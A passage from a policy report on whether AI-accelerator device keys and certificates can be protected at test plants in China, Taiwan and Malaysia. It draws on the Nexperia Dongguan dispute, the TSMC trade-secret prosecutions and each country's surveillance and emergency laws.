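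Asking staff about government visits is much more dangerous, because the honest answer may be a state secret. An auditor who presses an engineer for it could face questions under the Counterespionage Law, which defines espionage to include spying out state secrets or other material related to national security for a foreign organisation. Carlsson expects such fears to make companies reluctant to investigate thoroughly. The designer's own evidence is weaker as a result, because an auditor can look for traces of a forgery but cannot safely ask about the order behind it. The legal risk also gives auditors who would rather not know an excuse to search less carefully.

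A second regulation, Decree 835, applies if a foreign law requires the audit. Under the decree, as Debevoise explains it, the Ministry of Justice may identify a foreign measure as unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, after which no organisation or individual may carry it out or help to do so unless a Chinese party obtains a waiver. The authorities can order a company to stop and penalise it if it doesn't, and Chinese parties who suffer harm can sue. If the ministry identified an American chip-tracing rule as unlawful, the Suzhou plant could lawfully turn the auditor away, and might be obliged to. Chinese law would then allow a lawsuit against a customer that applied the American rule, but it provides no clear way to sue the officers who took the key file.

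Article 15 of Decree 834 also makes it harder for the designer to move the work to another country. It lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that, contrary to "normal market transaction principles", break off ordinary dealings with Chinese partners or discriminate against them, and so harm or threaten China's supply chains. Penalties include bans on trade and investment. Zhong Lun does not rule out that officials would apply the article to a company that moves a production line from China to Southeast Asia. In June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce issued detailed rules for these investigations. CISTEC reports that the rules allow the ministry to make on-site inquiries in foreign countries and let Chinese companies request an investigation, so the test house that lost the work could request one.

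Debevoise notes that China has used its comparable older powers relatively rarely, but the firm still advises companies announcing a move to avoid wording that could seem to discriminate against China. A designer that left Suzhou because its certificate counts looked wrong would have good reason to say it left over costs, and the plant's other customers would not learn of its suspicions.

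## The Nexperia dispute and control of a test plant in Dongguan

The Suzhou plant is hypothetical, but in October 2025 Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, lost control of a real test plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other simple parts for cars, phones and industrial equipment. It grew out of the chip division of Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought it between 2018 and 2020. After the Dutch government and a Dutch court intervened in the company, its Chinese unit stopped obeying the head office. In December 2026 that unit was still running the Dongguan plant on its own under the Nexperia name.

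Nexperia's parts carry no device keys or certificates, and nobody has shown that the Dongguan plant forged anything. The dispute raises the more basic question of whether a company can still direct a plant, or even see what it is doing, after falling out with the host state.

### Dongguan's share of output

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and traditionally sent them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines for packaging and testing. In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, the head of the Chinese unit says that about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from Dongguan before the dispute. According to S&P Global, Wingtech's chairman said that about 80 percent of finished-product capacity was in mainland China and 70 percent of that was in Dongguan, or 56 percent of the total. Both figures come from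 the Chinese side, but by either one Dongguan was bigger than all the other plants combined. Nexperia ships more than 110 billion parts a year, so the plant probably handled 60 to 80 billion of them.

On paper, the head office had complete authority over the plant. Wingtech owned the Dutch company, Nexperia B.V., which owned the Chinese subsidiaries.

In December 2024 the United States placed Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. It later extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. According to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials told the Netherlands in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose the American market if its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in his post.

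### Seven weeks of orders and counter-orders

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which the Dutch government had not used since 1952. In his explanation to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), Karremans accused Zhang of improperly moving production equipment, money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign entity that Zhang controlled outside the Nexperia group. He also said there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once the transfer had gone far enough.

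The order let the minister block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production capacity or know-how. News reports often said that the Netherlands had seized the company, which Karremans denied. The order required normal production and exports to continue at every plant in the world.

A court took control of Nexperia away from Wingtech. On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked for an investigation by the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a non-executive director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an independent administrator.

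China responded on 4 October with an export control on Nexperia's Chinese sites. As Karremans described it, the sites needed a licence to deliver to customers. In practice this amounted to a ban for several weeks, because nobody was sure how to get a licence and applications took a long time. Some customers had to stop production lines.

China eased the ban after the American and Chinese presidents met in late October. Its commerce ministry began exempting exports meant for civilian use, though The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025) notes that the ministry did not define civilian use. DW quotes the ministry as promising to consider "the actual situation of enterprises", which left officials free to decide which foreign customers the plant could supply.

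Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, citing the exemptions and constructive talks in Beijing. He kept only a requirement that Nexperia tell him about transfers of production equipment and knowledge between its sites. The two governments had largely undone their own measures within about seven weeks. But the court's measures remained in force, and the Dongguan plant did not resume following instructions from Nijmegen.

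### How the Chinese unit broke away

CEPA, an American policy institute, reports that the Chinese subsidiary told employees in writing to ignore directives from the Dutch head office and carry on as usual. SemiMedia's *Nexperia China affirms autonomous operation, emphasises supply chain commitment* (2025) reports that the subsidiary told customers in a letter on 23 October that it was rooted in China, operated independently and strictly followed Chinese law. According to Caixin's *Nexperia China Vows Stability as Dutch Freeze Sparks Global Supply Concerns* (2025), the subsidiary also promised normal production and unchanged quality controls.

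In *Update on company developments* (2025), published on 5 November, Nexperia's head office said the Chinese entities were ignoring lawful instructions and had refused to pay for wafers. It also accused them of misappropriating the company seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts, telling customers to pay into those accounts, and sending letters with false information to customers and suppliers. A Chinese company's official seal serves many of the functions that an authorised signature serves elsewhere. With the seals and the customers' money, local managers could sign contracts and pay staff without help from the head office in Nijmegen, even though it still owned the shares.

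The head office's remaining means of pressure was the supply of wafers, and the two sides disagree about when it cut them off. Pandaily's *Nexperia China Issues Statement on Wafer Supply Disruption* (2025) quotes a statement in which the Chinese unit said the Dutch side had unilaterally stopped supplying Dongguan from 26 October. The head office announced the suspension on 29 October and blamed the unpaid bills. A second Nexperia *Update on company developments* (2025), dated 14 November, claims that direct supply continued throughout October.

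The November update also shows that the head office by then had little view of the stock in its own plant. It argued that Dongguan had enough wafers and finished products for several months, but it inferred this from the number of wafers it had shipped, the minimum stock its rules required and the fact that China had been restricting exports. Not long afterwards, according to MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, journalists were asking about reports that Dongguan was low on wafers and carmakers were running short.

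On 27 November the head office published an open letter to the managers of its subsidiaries. Nexperia (2025) wrote that it had received no meaningful response to its calls, emails, proposed meetings and formal demands, and offered to bring in a neutral mediator.

### Parts the head office would not vouch for

Dutch News' *Nexperia warns customers over chips made in China* (2025) reported on 22 October that Nexperia had advised customers not to buy components from its Guangdong factory, in Dongguan, because it could not guarantee their quality. In its statement of 5 November, the head office said it could not guarantee the "intellectual property, technology, authenticity and quality standards" of anything the Chinese facility had delivered since 13 October. A letter to customers, described in The Standard's *Nexperia unsure if and when China unit will send chips*, set the cutoff at parts with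 "a week code of 42 and after". Week 42 of 2025 began on Monday 13 October, just after the Dutch intervention became public.

Nexperia cited a lack of oversight and did not report finding bad parts. The Chinese unit said its quality controls were still in place. Both statements could be true, because Nexperia was using "authentic" to describe a part's history. It called products from its other sites authentic because they used Nexperia wafers, approved materials and Nexperia's own processes. A good transistor from Dongguan might not count as authentic, because nobody in Nijmegen knew how the plant had made it.

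Customers who wanted to follow the warning had to check the parts' labels or markings. Nexperia's *Export Control Mitigation PCN*, a notice adding a Malaysian assembly site for some products, tells customers to identify the assembly site from the packing labels or, on some parts, from a vendor code in the marking. A packaging plant normally applies these marks itself, along with the date code. Anyone avoiding parts from week 42 onwards was therefore relying on Dongguan to date its parts honestly. Nothing suggests that it misdated them, and it had little reason to, since it was openly selling parts on its own authority. Still, a site that the head office no longer trusted controlled the only evidence of where and when a part was assembled.

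### Chinese wafers and unanswered requests

The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025. In a change notice from early 2025, Nexperia had already added a plant in Shanghai, WingSkySemi, as an extra source for one of its processes. The Shanghai plant would use wafers 12 inches across, while Nexperia's European plants use 8-inch ones. The unit's head told Yicai that after the break, the unit worked with Chinese manufacturers to introduce a 12-inch platform by the end of March 2026. The platform reached risk production (early batches made before a process is fully proven) in July and August.

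*Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that the unit's top executive described this as mass production less than 11 months after the cutoff. Yicai reported that the Dongguan plant was only gradually recovering its output in September, a more cautious account that is probably closer to the truth. But the unit expected to make its three main product lines entirely within China by the end of 2026. A second Chinese plant, in Wuxi, had started trial production of models that Nexperia normally makes in Malaysia and the Philippines.

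By then, according to Yicai, the Dutch head office had no access to the Chinese test plants. Nexperia (2026) said in a statement on 31 August that it had no control over the Chinese entities and that they played no part in its current operations. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that the head office kept sending Wingtech monthly financial information but got nothing of substance when it asked for figures on its own Chinese subsidiaries. Wingtech's auditor could not form an opinion on Wingtech's 2025 accounts.

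Nexperia's head office has since removed five Chinese subsidiaries it no longer controls from its financial statements, effective 1 October 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026), published on 1 December. The company recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, on revenue of $2.04 billion.

### Two courts with opposite orders

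In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept its emergency measures in place. One reason, according to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, was that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. The court also saw signs that Zhang, under the threat of sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation. It said a rift since October 2025 between the Chinese divisions and the European and Southeast Asian ones had severely disrupted production. According to CMS, the investigation also covers Nexperia's dealings with the Dutch government and its disputes with the Chinese affiliates.

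Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan in May 2026 for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. In August the Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets and the Dutch company's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. Those stakes are the legal basis of any claim Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen has to run the plant. On 2 November the court barred six respondents from selling shares in Nexperia or disposing of certain intellectual property.

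Two days later Wingtech disclosed that Nexperia had sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese Nexperia entities in Amsterdam for $2 billion. According to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026), Nexperia alleges that the defendants broke internal agreements and built a separate supply chain in China to compete with it. Wingtech dismissed this as a one-sided assertion.

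The Enterprise Chamber issued an interim ruling on 11 November. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court found Wingtech's actions were an "abuse of law" and ordered it to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. The court also forbade Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business or using the Dongguan court's order to stop sales of intellectual property. Most breaches carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total.

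Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), it also warned that anyone who helped violate the Chinese court's orders might face liability under Chinese law. A person with business in both China and the Netherlands could therefore face liability in one country for obeying the other.

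In November Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said that the company could still reunite with its Chinese operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Wingtech says, however, that the officials the court appointed to run Nexperia have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese companies and outside investors take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are currently seeking such a division.

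### Who was at fault

The Dutch government blames Zhang, whose transfers it says threatened Europe's supply of basic chips. China's commerce ministry says it told Dutch officials during the Beijing talks that the "root cause" lies with the Dutch side. It has since named the court ruling that took control from Wingtech as a key obstacle to a settlement. Nexperia's head office blames the managers in China for the missed deliveries, and the court-appointed officials say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. Wingtech says it has shown restraint throughout and that the officials are discriminating against Chinese investors to expropriate it. It appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025. Just Auto reports that Wingtech argued the Enterprise Chamber had acted in a single day without hearing its side.

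The order of events partly supports the Chinese account, because the Dutch measures came first and Beijing imposed its export control four days after the ministerial order. Whether the Dutch measures were justified depends on what Zhang was doing. The Enterprise Chamber had so far found only good reasons for doubt and ordered an investigation. Neither point explains why the Chinese unit stayed independent after Beijing had reopened exports and The Hague had suspended its order. The head office's complaint is stronger here, because the unit described itself as independent and built its own wafer supply.

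It is much less clear whether the Chinese state told the unit to break away. There is no published order to do so, and the state's open measures concerned exports, assets and shares. Beijing did not issue Decree 834, which contains emergency powers over production, until 2026. The local managers may have acted out of loyalty to Wingtech, fear of the authorities, or a belief that breaking away would keep the plant open. Because Wingtech and the Chinese state wanted much the same thing, the case can't be used to separate an owner's power from a state's. An American designer that hires an independent Chinese test house would not itself have a hostile owner, but it would also own no shares in the plant.

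### If the plant had held device keys

Suppose that Dongguan had been testing AI accelerators and giving them their identities when it broke with the head office.

Nexperia could set a cutoff at week 42 because the plant could no longer tamper with parts shipped earlier. If the plant had injected keys into AI chips and archived the key files, it could also have copied the identities of chips it had already shipped. If the designer sold a million accelerators a year, 70 percent of them through Dongguan, and the plant kept its files for a year, the identities of about 700,000 chips already in customers' hands could have been copied. The designer could revoke all of those identities, but its customers would lose the use of those genuine chips.

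With sealed keys and a signing machine on the factory floor, only certificates issued after the break would have been in doubt. The designer would want verifiers to reject those certificates, but their dates might be unreliable, because whoever controls the machine may also be able to set its clock. A copy of the full list of certificates, held outside China and up to date on the day of the break, would let verifiers identify the later ones without relying on dates. The designer might also find it hard to keep rejecting them. In late November 2025, six weeks after the break, Nexperia's customers were still reporting that their production lines were about to stop, and a designer facing a similar shortage would be under heavy pressure to accept whatever the plant had signed.

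If the signing key had stayed in Nijmegen, the head office could have cut the plant's connection to it. The plant might then have set up its own certification authority, much as the Chinese unit opened its own bank accounts and found its own wafers. Chips certified by that authority would be real and openly labelled, so this would not be forgery in the usual sense. But Chinese data centres might accept the new authority while foreign verifiers refused it, and a treaty inspector who recognised both authorities would have to make sure no chip was using two identities.

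An accelerator plant would have been weaker than Dongguan mainly because of its wafers. Chinese factories can make wafers for transistors, but TSMC's most advanced wafers would be far harder to replace, so the stock on site at the time of the break would have limited how many new physical chips the plant could finish. Clones and false enrolments need no silicon, so the stock would not have limited them.

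Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen knew that something was wrong because its emails went unanswered, its bills went unpaid, and the Dongguan plant's managers told customers in writing that they were operating independently. A test plant acting under a secret order, such as one issued under China's National Intelligence Law, would try to avoid giving these signs.

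## Taiwan's powers over its foundries and test houses

An American designer that wanted to leave Suzhou or Dongguan could move its final testing to Taiwan. TSMC already makes most advanced accelerator wafers there. ASE, the world's largest test house, and King Yuan Electronics, a testing specialist, have their main plants there too. Suppose two officers from the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's chief intelligence agency, brought the Suzhou demands to a test house in Hsinchu. They would want it to hand over a copy of the key file, enrol 500 public keys under the identifiers of failed chips, and tell the customer nothing.

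In peacetime the officers would have limited legal means of obtaining the key file and no clear legal basis for the other two demands, though their legal position could be much stronger in a declared emergency.

### What each law could demand

| Law | Who must help | Does it reach a chip plant? | Who approves | Active help or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication Security and Surveillance Act | Telecoms, public-network and postal operators | As a target, but not as a helper | Usually a court | Active help, from operators only |
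| National Intelligence Services Act | Intelligence agencies and their staff | Only indirectly | The agencies themselves | No general duty on companies |
| Cyber Security Management Act | Government bodies and designated organisations | Only if a ministry designates it | The responsible ministry | Security plans, audits and incident reports |
| Code of Criminal Procedure | Anyone who holds evidence | Yes | Normally a judge | Disclosure and seizure |
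| All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act | Owners of useful property and people with useful skills | Yes, mainly after an emergency decree | The president and cabinet, then the legislature | Possibly active help |

Taiwan's clearest duty of technical assistance is in Article 14 of *The Communication Security and Surveillance Act* (2024, Ministry of Justice English text). It requires operators to supply facilities and staff for wiretaps, and telecoms companies to build wiretapping capability into their systems. But the duty covers only telecoms companies, those who set up public telecoms networks, and postal businesses. Chambers, a legal guide publisher, explains that a telecoms service in Taiwan means public communication over a public network. A factory network that connects testers to a signing machine is not a public network.

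The state could still tap the plant's communications. For a criminal wiretap, a prosecutor must show a court sufficient evidence of a listed offence and explain why other methods would be difficult or useless. The rules are looser for intelligence taps. Article 7 lets the head of the intelligence authority approve taps on foreign forces and their agents, though a High Court judge must normally consent first if the target is a registered resident of Taiwan. If the designer sent its key file to Hsinchu unencrypted, a tap could capture it without the plant knowing.

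A critic writing for the Global Taiwan Institute, a think tank in Washington, presents evidence that authorities often skipped these procedures and simply wrote to the operators. The evidence concerns customer records, not help with a forgery, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring Taiwan's practice from its statutes.

The National Intelligence Services Act has no counterpart to Article 7 of China's intelligence law, which binds every organisation and citizen. It mostly regulates the agencies and their staff. In 2019, legislators raised its penalties for intelligence personnel who spy for an outside power, as Lin reported in *Laws bolstered to counter espionage*. The Act does let the agencies collect information covertly, including through people they recruit. An engineer at the signing station could therefore agree to help, as in Suzhou, but I know of nothing in the Act that would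 require the company to help.

The Cyber Security Management Act covers government agencies and certain other bodies, including operators of critical infrastructure. The English text from the Ministry of Digital Affairs adds companies under government control that the responsible authority designates as important to cyber security. Taiwan counts its science parks as critical infrastructure, so a ministry could plausibly designate a foundry or test house inside one. The plant would then have to keep a security plan, accept audits and report incidents. An auditor might learn where the key file is and how the plant protects it, but these duties are meant to defend systems, and making a false enrolment would be close to doing the opposite.

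That leaves criminal procedure as the officers' best route to the key file. A judge can issue a warrant to search the premises of someone who is not a suspect, including for electronic records, if there is probable cause to believe the evidence is there. Prosecutors investigating a ring of chip smugglers might well meet that test. Intelligence officers who only wanted the keys would not, unless they found a prosecutor willing to present the request as a criminal case. Even then, a warrant would let them take the key file but would not oblige an engineer to put 500 new keys through the signing machine.

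The officers would also have weak legal grounds for demanding silence. Taiwan's rule that criminal investigations are confidential mainly binds the officials and lawyers who take part, so a searched company could usually warn its customer. It could also ask a court to set the seizure aside. State-secrets law might change this if the officers classified their request, but the manager in Hsinchu, unlike the one in Suzhou, would at least have a forum in which to contest the demand.

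### Laws that protect the customer

Article 23 of Taiwan's constitution allows the state to restrict people's rights only by law and only as far as necessary for purposes such as averting a crisis or keeping order. The officers would so need a statute for the enrolment, and would have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. The Constitutional Court can strike down laws that fail this test, but the process is slow. For most of 2025 the court issued no judgments because of a political fight over how many justices it needed to rule.

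Trade-secret law gives the designer more direct protection. A device key is a random number, but its secrecy gives it commercial value, so a file of keys probably qualifies as a trade secret. Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Act bars officials who learn a secret through their duties from using it, or from disclosing it without good reason. Prosecutors who lawfully seized the key file would have no right to clone chips with it.

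In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to set prison terms of five to twelve years for stealing trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for the benefit of foreign or hostile powers. A lesser offence covers taking such secrets for use abroad. The amendment sends these cases to a specialised court, according to the law firm TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). The government's list of protected technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below, advanced packaging and chip security.

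These offences deal with secrets leaving Taiwan. An engineer who sold the key file to a Chinese buyer would risk a long sentence, though a court might have to decide whether a list of keys counts as chip security technology or just as data. An order from Taiwan's government, for its own use, would not fit the offences, so the 2022 amendments protect a foreign designer much better from foreign spies than from that government.

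### The TSMC prosecutions

Taiwan's courts have used the amended Act. Prosecutors brought charges in August 2025 over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The main defendant, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, and wanted to help it win orders. According to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, he began asking former colleagues in August 2023 to open internal files on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, lacked access to the database, so he borrowed the accounts of colleagues who did not know what he was doing. He sent photographs to Chen Li-ming over about 13 months.

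In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six in the TSMC leak case, under the National Security Act and other laws (中央社, *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞*, 2026). The Supreme Court rejected their appeals on 30 July. Two other engineers received three and two years and did not appeal. A Tokyo Electron employee who destroyed evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence (謝, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, 2026).

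The sentences are heavy given that the information went to a friendly country's supplier, which was trying to sell equipment to TSMC. A later case, which remains unproven, has an alleged Chinese link. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, reports that prosecutors charged a former deputy manager in July 2026 with copying 21 confidential documents. They say the case grew out of an investigation into a spy network tied to the Chinese military.

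For a chip designer, the convictions are good evidence that insiders who steal face real punishment, but they give less assurance that theft will be prevented. Device keys are much easier to photograph than a manufacturing process. A 256-bit key is 64 hexadecimal characters long, so a 50-line screen can show 50 keys, and 40 photographs would capture 2,000. Because the cases involved private theft, they also don't show how a court would treat an engineer who copied keys because a Taiwanese agency told him to.

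### What an emergency decree could change

The 2001 mobilization act separates peacetime preparation from mobilization. Mobilization begins when the president issues an emergency decree because war has broken out or is imminent, or because there is an urgent crisis. According to training slides from the defence ministry's mobilization agency, a decree is allowed only when existing law cannot handle the situation and there is no time for normal legislation. It can temporarily replace or alter statutes. The cabinet must approve the decree first, and it must go to the legislature within ten days, according to a companion set of slides. If the legislature refuses its consent, the decree lapses at once.

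The president must submit an emergency decree to the legislature for ratification within ten days, but an enrolment takes only an afternoon and could be finished before then. A decree could in principle suspend the warrant requirement or the limits on officials' use of trade secrets. Taiwan's constitutional judges ruled in 2002 that decrees must be detailed and that the legislature must review any further rules needed to carry them out, which makes a vague, secret decree about chip keys hard to defend. The most recent decree followed the 1999 earthquake and let officials requisition property such as vacant land, empty buildings and vehicles.

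The state's powers over a plant during a mobilization are unclear. In February 2023 the Ministry of National Defense (2023) called the Act's provisions on requisition insufficient and proposed amendments. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the amendments raised concerns about personal liberties, and the ministry soon withdrew them. 許, writing in a Taiwanese military journal, found that the wartime requisition rules were scattered across subordinate regulations, that different agencies issued the orders, and that the law set no clear penalties for disobeying them.

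The rules for mobilization drills give some idea of what officials have in mind. The property rules cover machinery, research facilities and "other fixed facilities", which could include a signing machine. The labour rules cover machine operators and technology staff, so they concern active work as well as the handover of records. Neither set would justify a real enrolment in peacetime, because both apply only to the needs of a drill. In a war, though, similar powers over both the machine and the engineer would be enough to produce certificates.

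The most likely order of this kind would be fairly innocent. Suppose the designer's link to Hsinchu failed during a crisis, and the government wanted 500 accelerators finished for its own data centres. It might tell the test house to certify them locally without the designer's approval. The chips would be genuine, but the government would have shown that it could issue identities on its own, and a foreign verifier could not tell these enrolments from false ones.

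Taiwan is therefore a fairly safe place to make and test AI chips in peacetime, partly because of its statutes. They impose no general duty to assist intelligence work, require officers to get a judge's approval before obtaining the key file, and usually let the company disclose the demand. They protect customers less well against an emergency decree or informal pressure. A government fund owns about 6 percent of TSMC and has a seat on its board, so officials can make requests without citing any law.

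### If Taiwan lost control of the plants

All these legal protections assume that Taiwan's government still controls the territory. 國防部全民防衛動員署's *116-117 年度全民防衛動員準備綱領*, the government's mobilization guidelines for 2027 and 2028, direct ministries to prepare for pressure from Chinese forces up to a possible high-intensity blockade. They call for surveys of manufacturers' capacity and skilled production workers, and for planning in 15 categories of civilian and industrial goods such as steel and copper. They also show that the revised mobilization act is still being drafted. They don't mention device keys or certificates, so what would happen to chip identities has to be inferred from how plants make and store them.

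In a blockade, Taiwanese law would still apply and the plants might keep working for a while. If they finished 10,000 accelerators a week for one designer, 120,000 chips with valid identities would be in warehouses after 12 weeks. If the blockade also cut the undersea cables, a signing machine abroad could not certify new chips, and the designer would be tempted to allow local signing just as the risk of losing the plant was rising. But a blockade gives warning, so the designer could use the time to delete old key files, cap the number of certificates the local machine may issue, and hold back certificates until the chips have left the island.

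An occupier would gain everything on the site. With injected keys, the damage would depend on how long the plant keeps its files. At 10,000 chips a week, four weeks of files would expose 40,000 identities, and a year of files would expose 520,000, most of them in chips already running in other countries. With sealed keys, those chips would be safe from cloning, but the occupier would control the signing machine. If it held both the foundry and the test house, it might also recover the secrets that authenticate certificate requests. The occupier could then enrol keys that exist only in software, until the designer revoked the machine's authority.

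If Taiwan were occupied, verifiers would start to care about when each stage of a chip's production took place. An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to process, so a chip begun under Taiwanese control could receive its key under occupation. The wafer's date matters for sabotage of the random number generator at the foundry. For sealed keys, the certificate's issue date matters most. For injected keys, neither date is enough, and the designer needs to know whether the plant had destroyed the chip's key file before the takeover.

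As in Dongguan, a list of issued certificates kept abroad would protect verifiers against backdating. If the designer copied the list every day, only about a day's output, some 1,400 chips, would be in doubt. The designer could also revoke the identities of the 120,000 chips stranded in the warehouses without harming customers, since none had received them.

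## Malaysian law and the Chinese-owned test plant in Penang

Malaysia does about 13 percent of the world's chip packaging and testing, and companies often go there to have this work done outside China and Taiwan. AMD has used a plant in Penang for more than 50 years, but a Chinese company has owned most of it since 2016. The plant's owner and host state might want different things, whereas in the Nexperia dispute the Chinese owner of the Dongguan test plant and the Chinese state wanted much the same thing. Malaysian police can enter the Penang plant, and the Chinese authorities can give orders to its majority owner.

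There is no public evidence that either state has asked the Penang plant for device keys.

### How the plant came to have a Chinese owner

In October 2015 AMD agreed to put its assembly and test plants in Penang and Suzhou into joint ventures with Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, now Tongfu Microelectronics. (The Suzhou test house in the earlier example is invented and unrelated to AMD's.) AMD (2015) announced that the Chinese company would hold a controlling 85 percent, and that about 1,700 employees and the management team would move with the plants. The sale closed on 29 April 2016. According to AMD (2016), the buyer paid $371 million for its share, valuing the two plants together at $436 million.

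Tongfu still indirectly owns 85 percent of the Penang company, according to its annual report (通富微电, *2025 年年度报告*, 2026). Tongfu's chairman, Shi Lei, is also a director of Sky Giant Investment, one of the holding companies Tongfu used to buy the plants. In a filing for the first quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) reported owning 15 percent of both of its ventures with Tongfu and buying $718 million from them, up from $497 million a year earlier. AMD had also lent one of the ventures $100 million. In the second quarter, AMD reported $594 million of purchases from related companies, mostly for assembly and testing, but the note listing these purchases no longer named Tongfu.

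Tongfu's 85 percent stake gives it nearly full legal control. Under Malaysian company law, shareholders with a simple majority can normally replace the directors of a private company, and those with 75 percent can rewrite its constitution. AMD's 15 percent is too small to block either, though the joint-venture contracts may give it vetoes or inspection rights.

### What the plant tests

The Penang plant seems to handle both stages at which a chip can get its identity. TechPowerUp (2022) reported that it did everything from wafer sorting to final testing. Tongfu's annual report says that wafer testing in Penang went into production in October 2025. That may refer to a new line, or the earlier account may have been premature. InvestPenang's *TF-AMD Expands its Presence in Malaysia with New Manufacturing Site* describes a second site that was due to nearly triple the floor space to 2.3 million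 square feet. Penang had revenue of 9.4 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) in 2025, compared with 8.0 billion for Suzhou.

There is fairly good evidence that Tongfu as a group works on AI accelerators, but it is harder to establish whether any pass through Penang. SemiMedia's *Tongfu becomes AMD's largest packaging and testing supplier* (2024) reports that Tongfu's long-term agreement with AMD covers AI accelerators. The stockbrokers 陈 and 陈 (2025), in *AI 浪潮下，AMD 合力与先进封装的价值重估之路*, write that Tongfu took part in packaging and test projects for AMD's Instinct MI300 accelerator in 2024. Liang, in *China-based Tongfu Microelectronics underpins AMD's new MI300 APU*, had reported a role for the company a year earlier. Tongfu also has several plants in mainland China, and none of these accounts places the accelerator work in Penang.

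Some evidence suggests that the Penang plant handles AI accelerators, but it is not conclusive. Tongfu says that in 2025 its Penang and Suzhou plants focused on improving their ability to package and test AI and other high-performance chips, and that Penang validated the packaging of a 3-nanometre product made from several chips. That product could be an accelerator, but AMD also sells server processors that fit the description. DIGITIMES reports that Tongfu's planned expansion in Penang is for the kind of packaging that accelerators use, and that the joint venture reportedly packages many of the processors for Sony's PlayStation 5. AMD is also investing in Taiwan, where in May 2026 it announced more than $10 billion of investment, partly to expand advanced packaging for AI infrastructure (AMD 2026).

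The Penang plant may well test some accelerators, or parts of them, but nobody has shown that it does. It is also unknown whether the plant writes keys into any of the chips it tests. Any such keys would matter even if the plant handled only server processors, because AMD's server processors can also attest, and customers rely on this to keep data secret from the cloud company running the machine. The rest of this section assumes that the plant tests accelerators and handles their keys.

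### Handing over keys to Malaysian police

Suppose a Malaysian police inspector made the same demands of the Penang plant that the officers made in Suzhou: a copy of the key file, 500 extra enrolments, and that the plant tell AMD nothing.

He could probably get the key file. Section 116B of the Criminal Procedure Code, printed in Laws of Malaysia's *Malaysia Criminal Procedure Code Amendment no. 2 2012* (2012), entitles an officer of at least his rank to access "computerized data whether stored in a computer or otherwise" during a search. Access includes the passwords, encryption and decryption codes, software and hardware needed to make sense of the data, so if the plant encrypts the file, it must also provide the means to decrypt it. Police normally need a magistrate's warrant to search, but in some investigations they can search without one.

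Section 116B is a disclosure power, so it would give the inspector injected keys but not sealed ones. It is less clear whether the section covers a chip whose key the test equipment can still read. The inspector could argue that a chip on the tester is a place where data is stored, and that the tester is the "hardware" he needs to read it. That argument might work for chips in the building on the day of the search. It would be much harder to apply the section to an order to add a read-out step to next month's production, because the keys for those chips do not exist yet.

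Malaysian law mostly requires active help from communications companies. The Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 has a rule on access to encrypted data and requires licensed operators to help the authorities enforce the law. The Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention* notes that the Act requires the Public Prosecutor's authorisation for interception. The provisions quoted in the *Electronic Evidence Fiche* (2022) from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime also let officials specify the technical capability for interception. A legal overview from the Global Network Initiative (2017), a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, warns that the authorities can interpret these powers broadly. But the warning concerns network operators and service providers, and a test plant is neither unless it also sells communications services.

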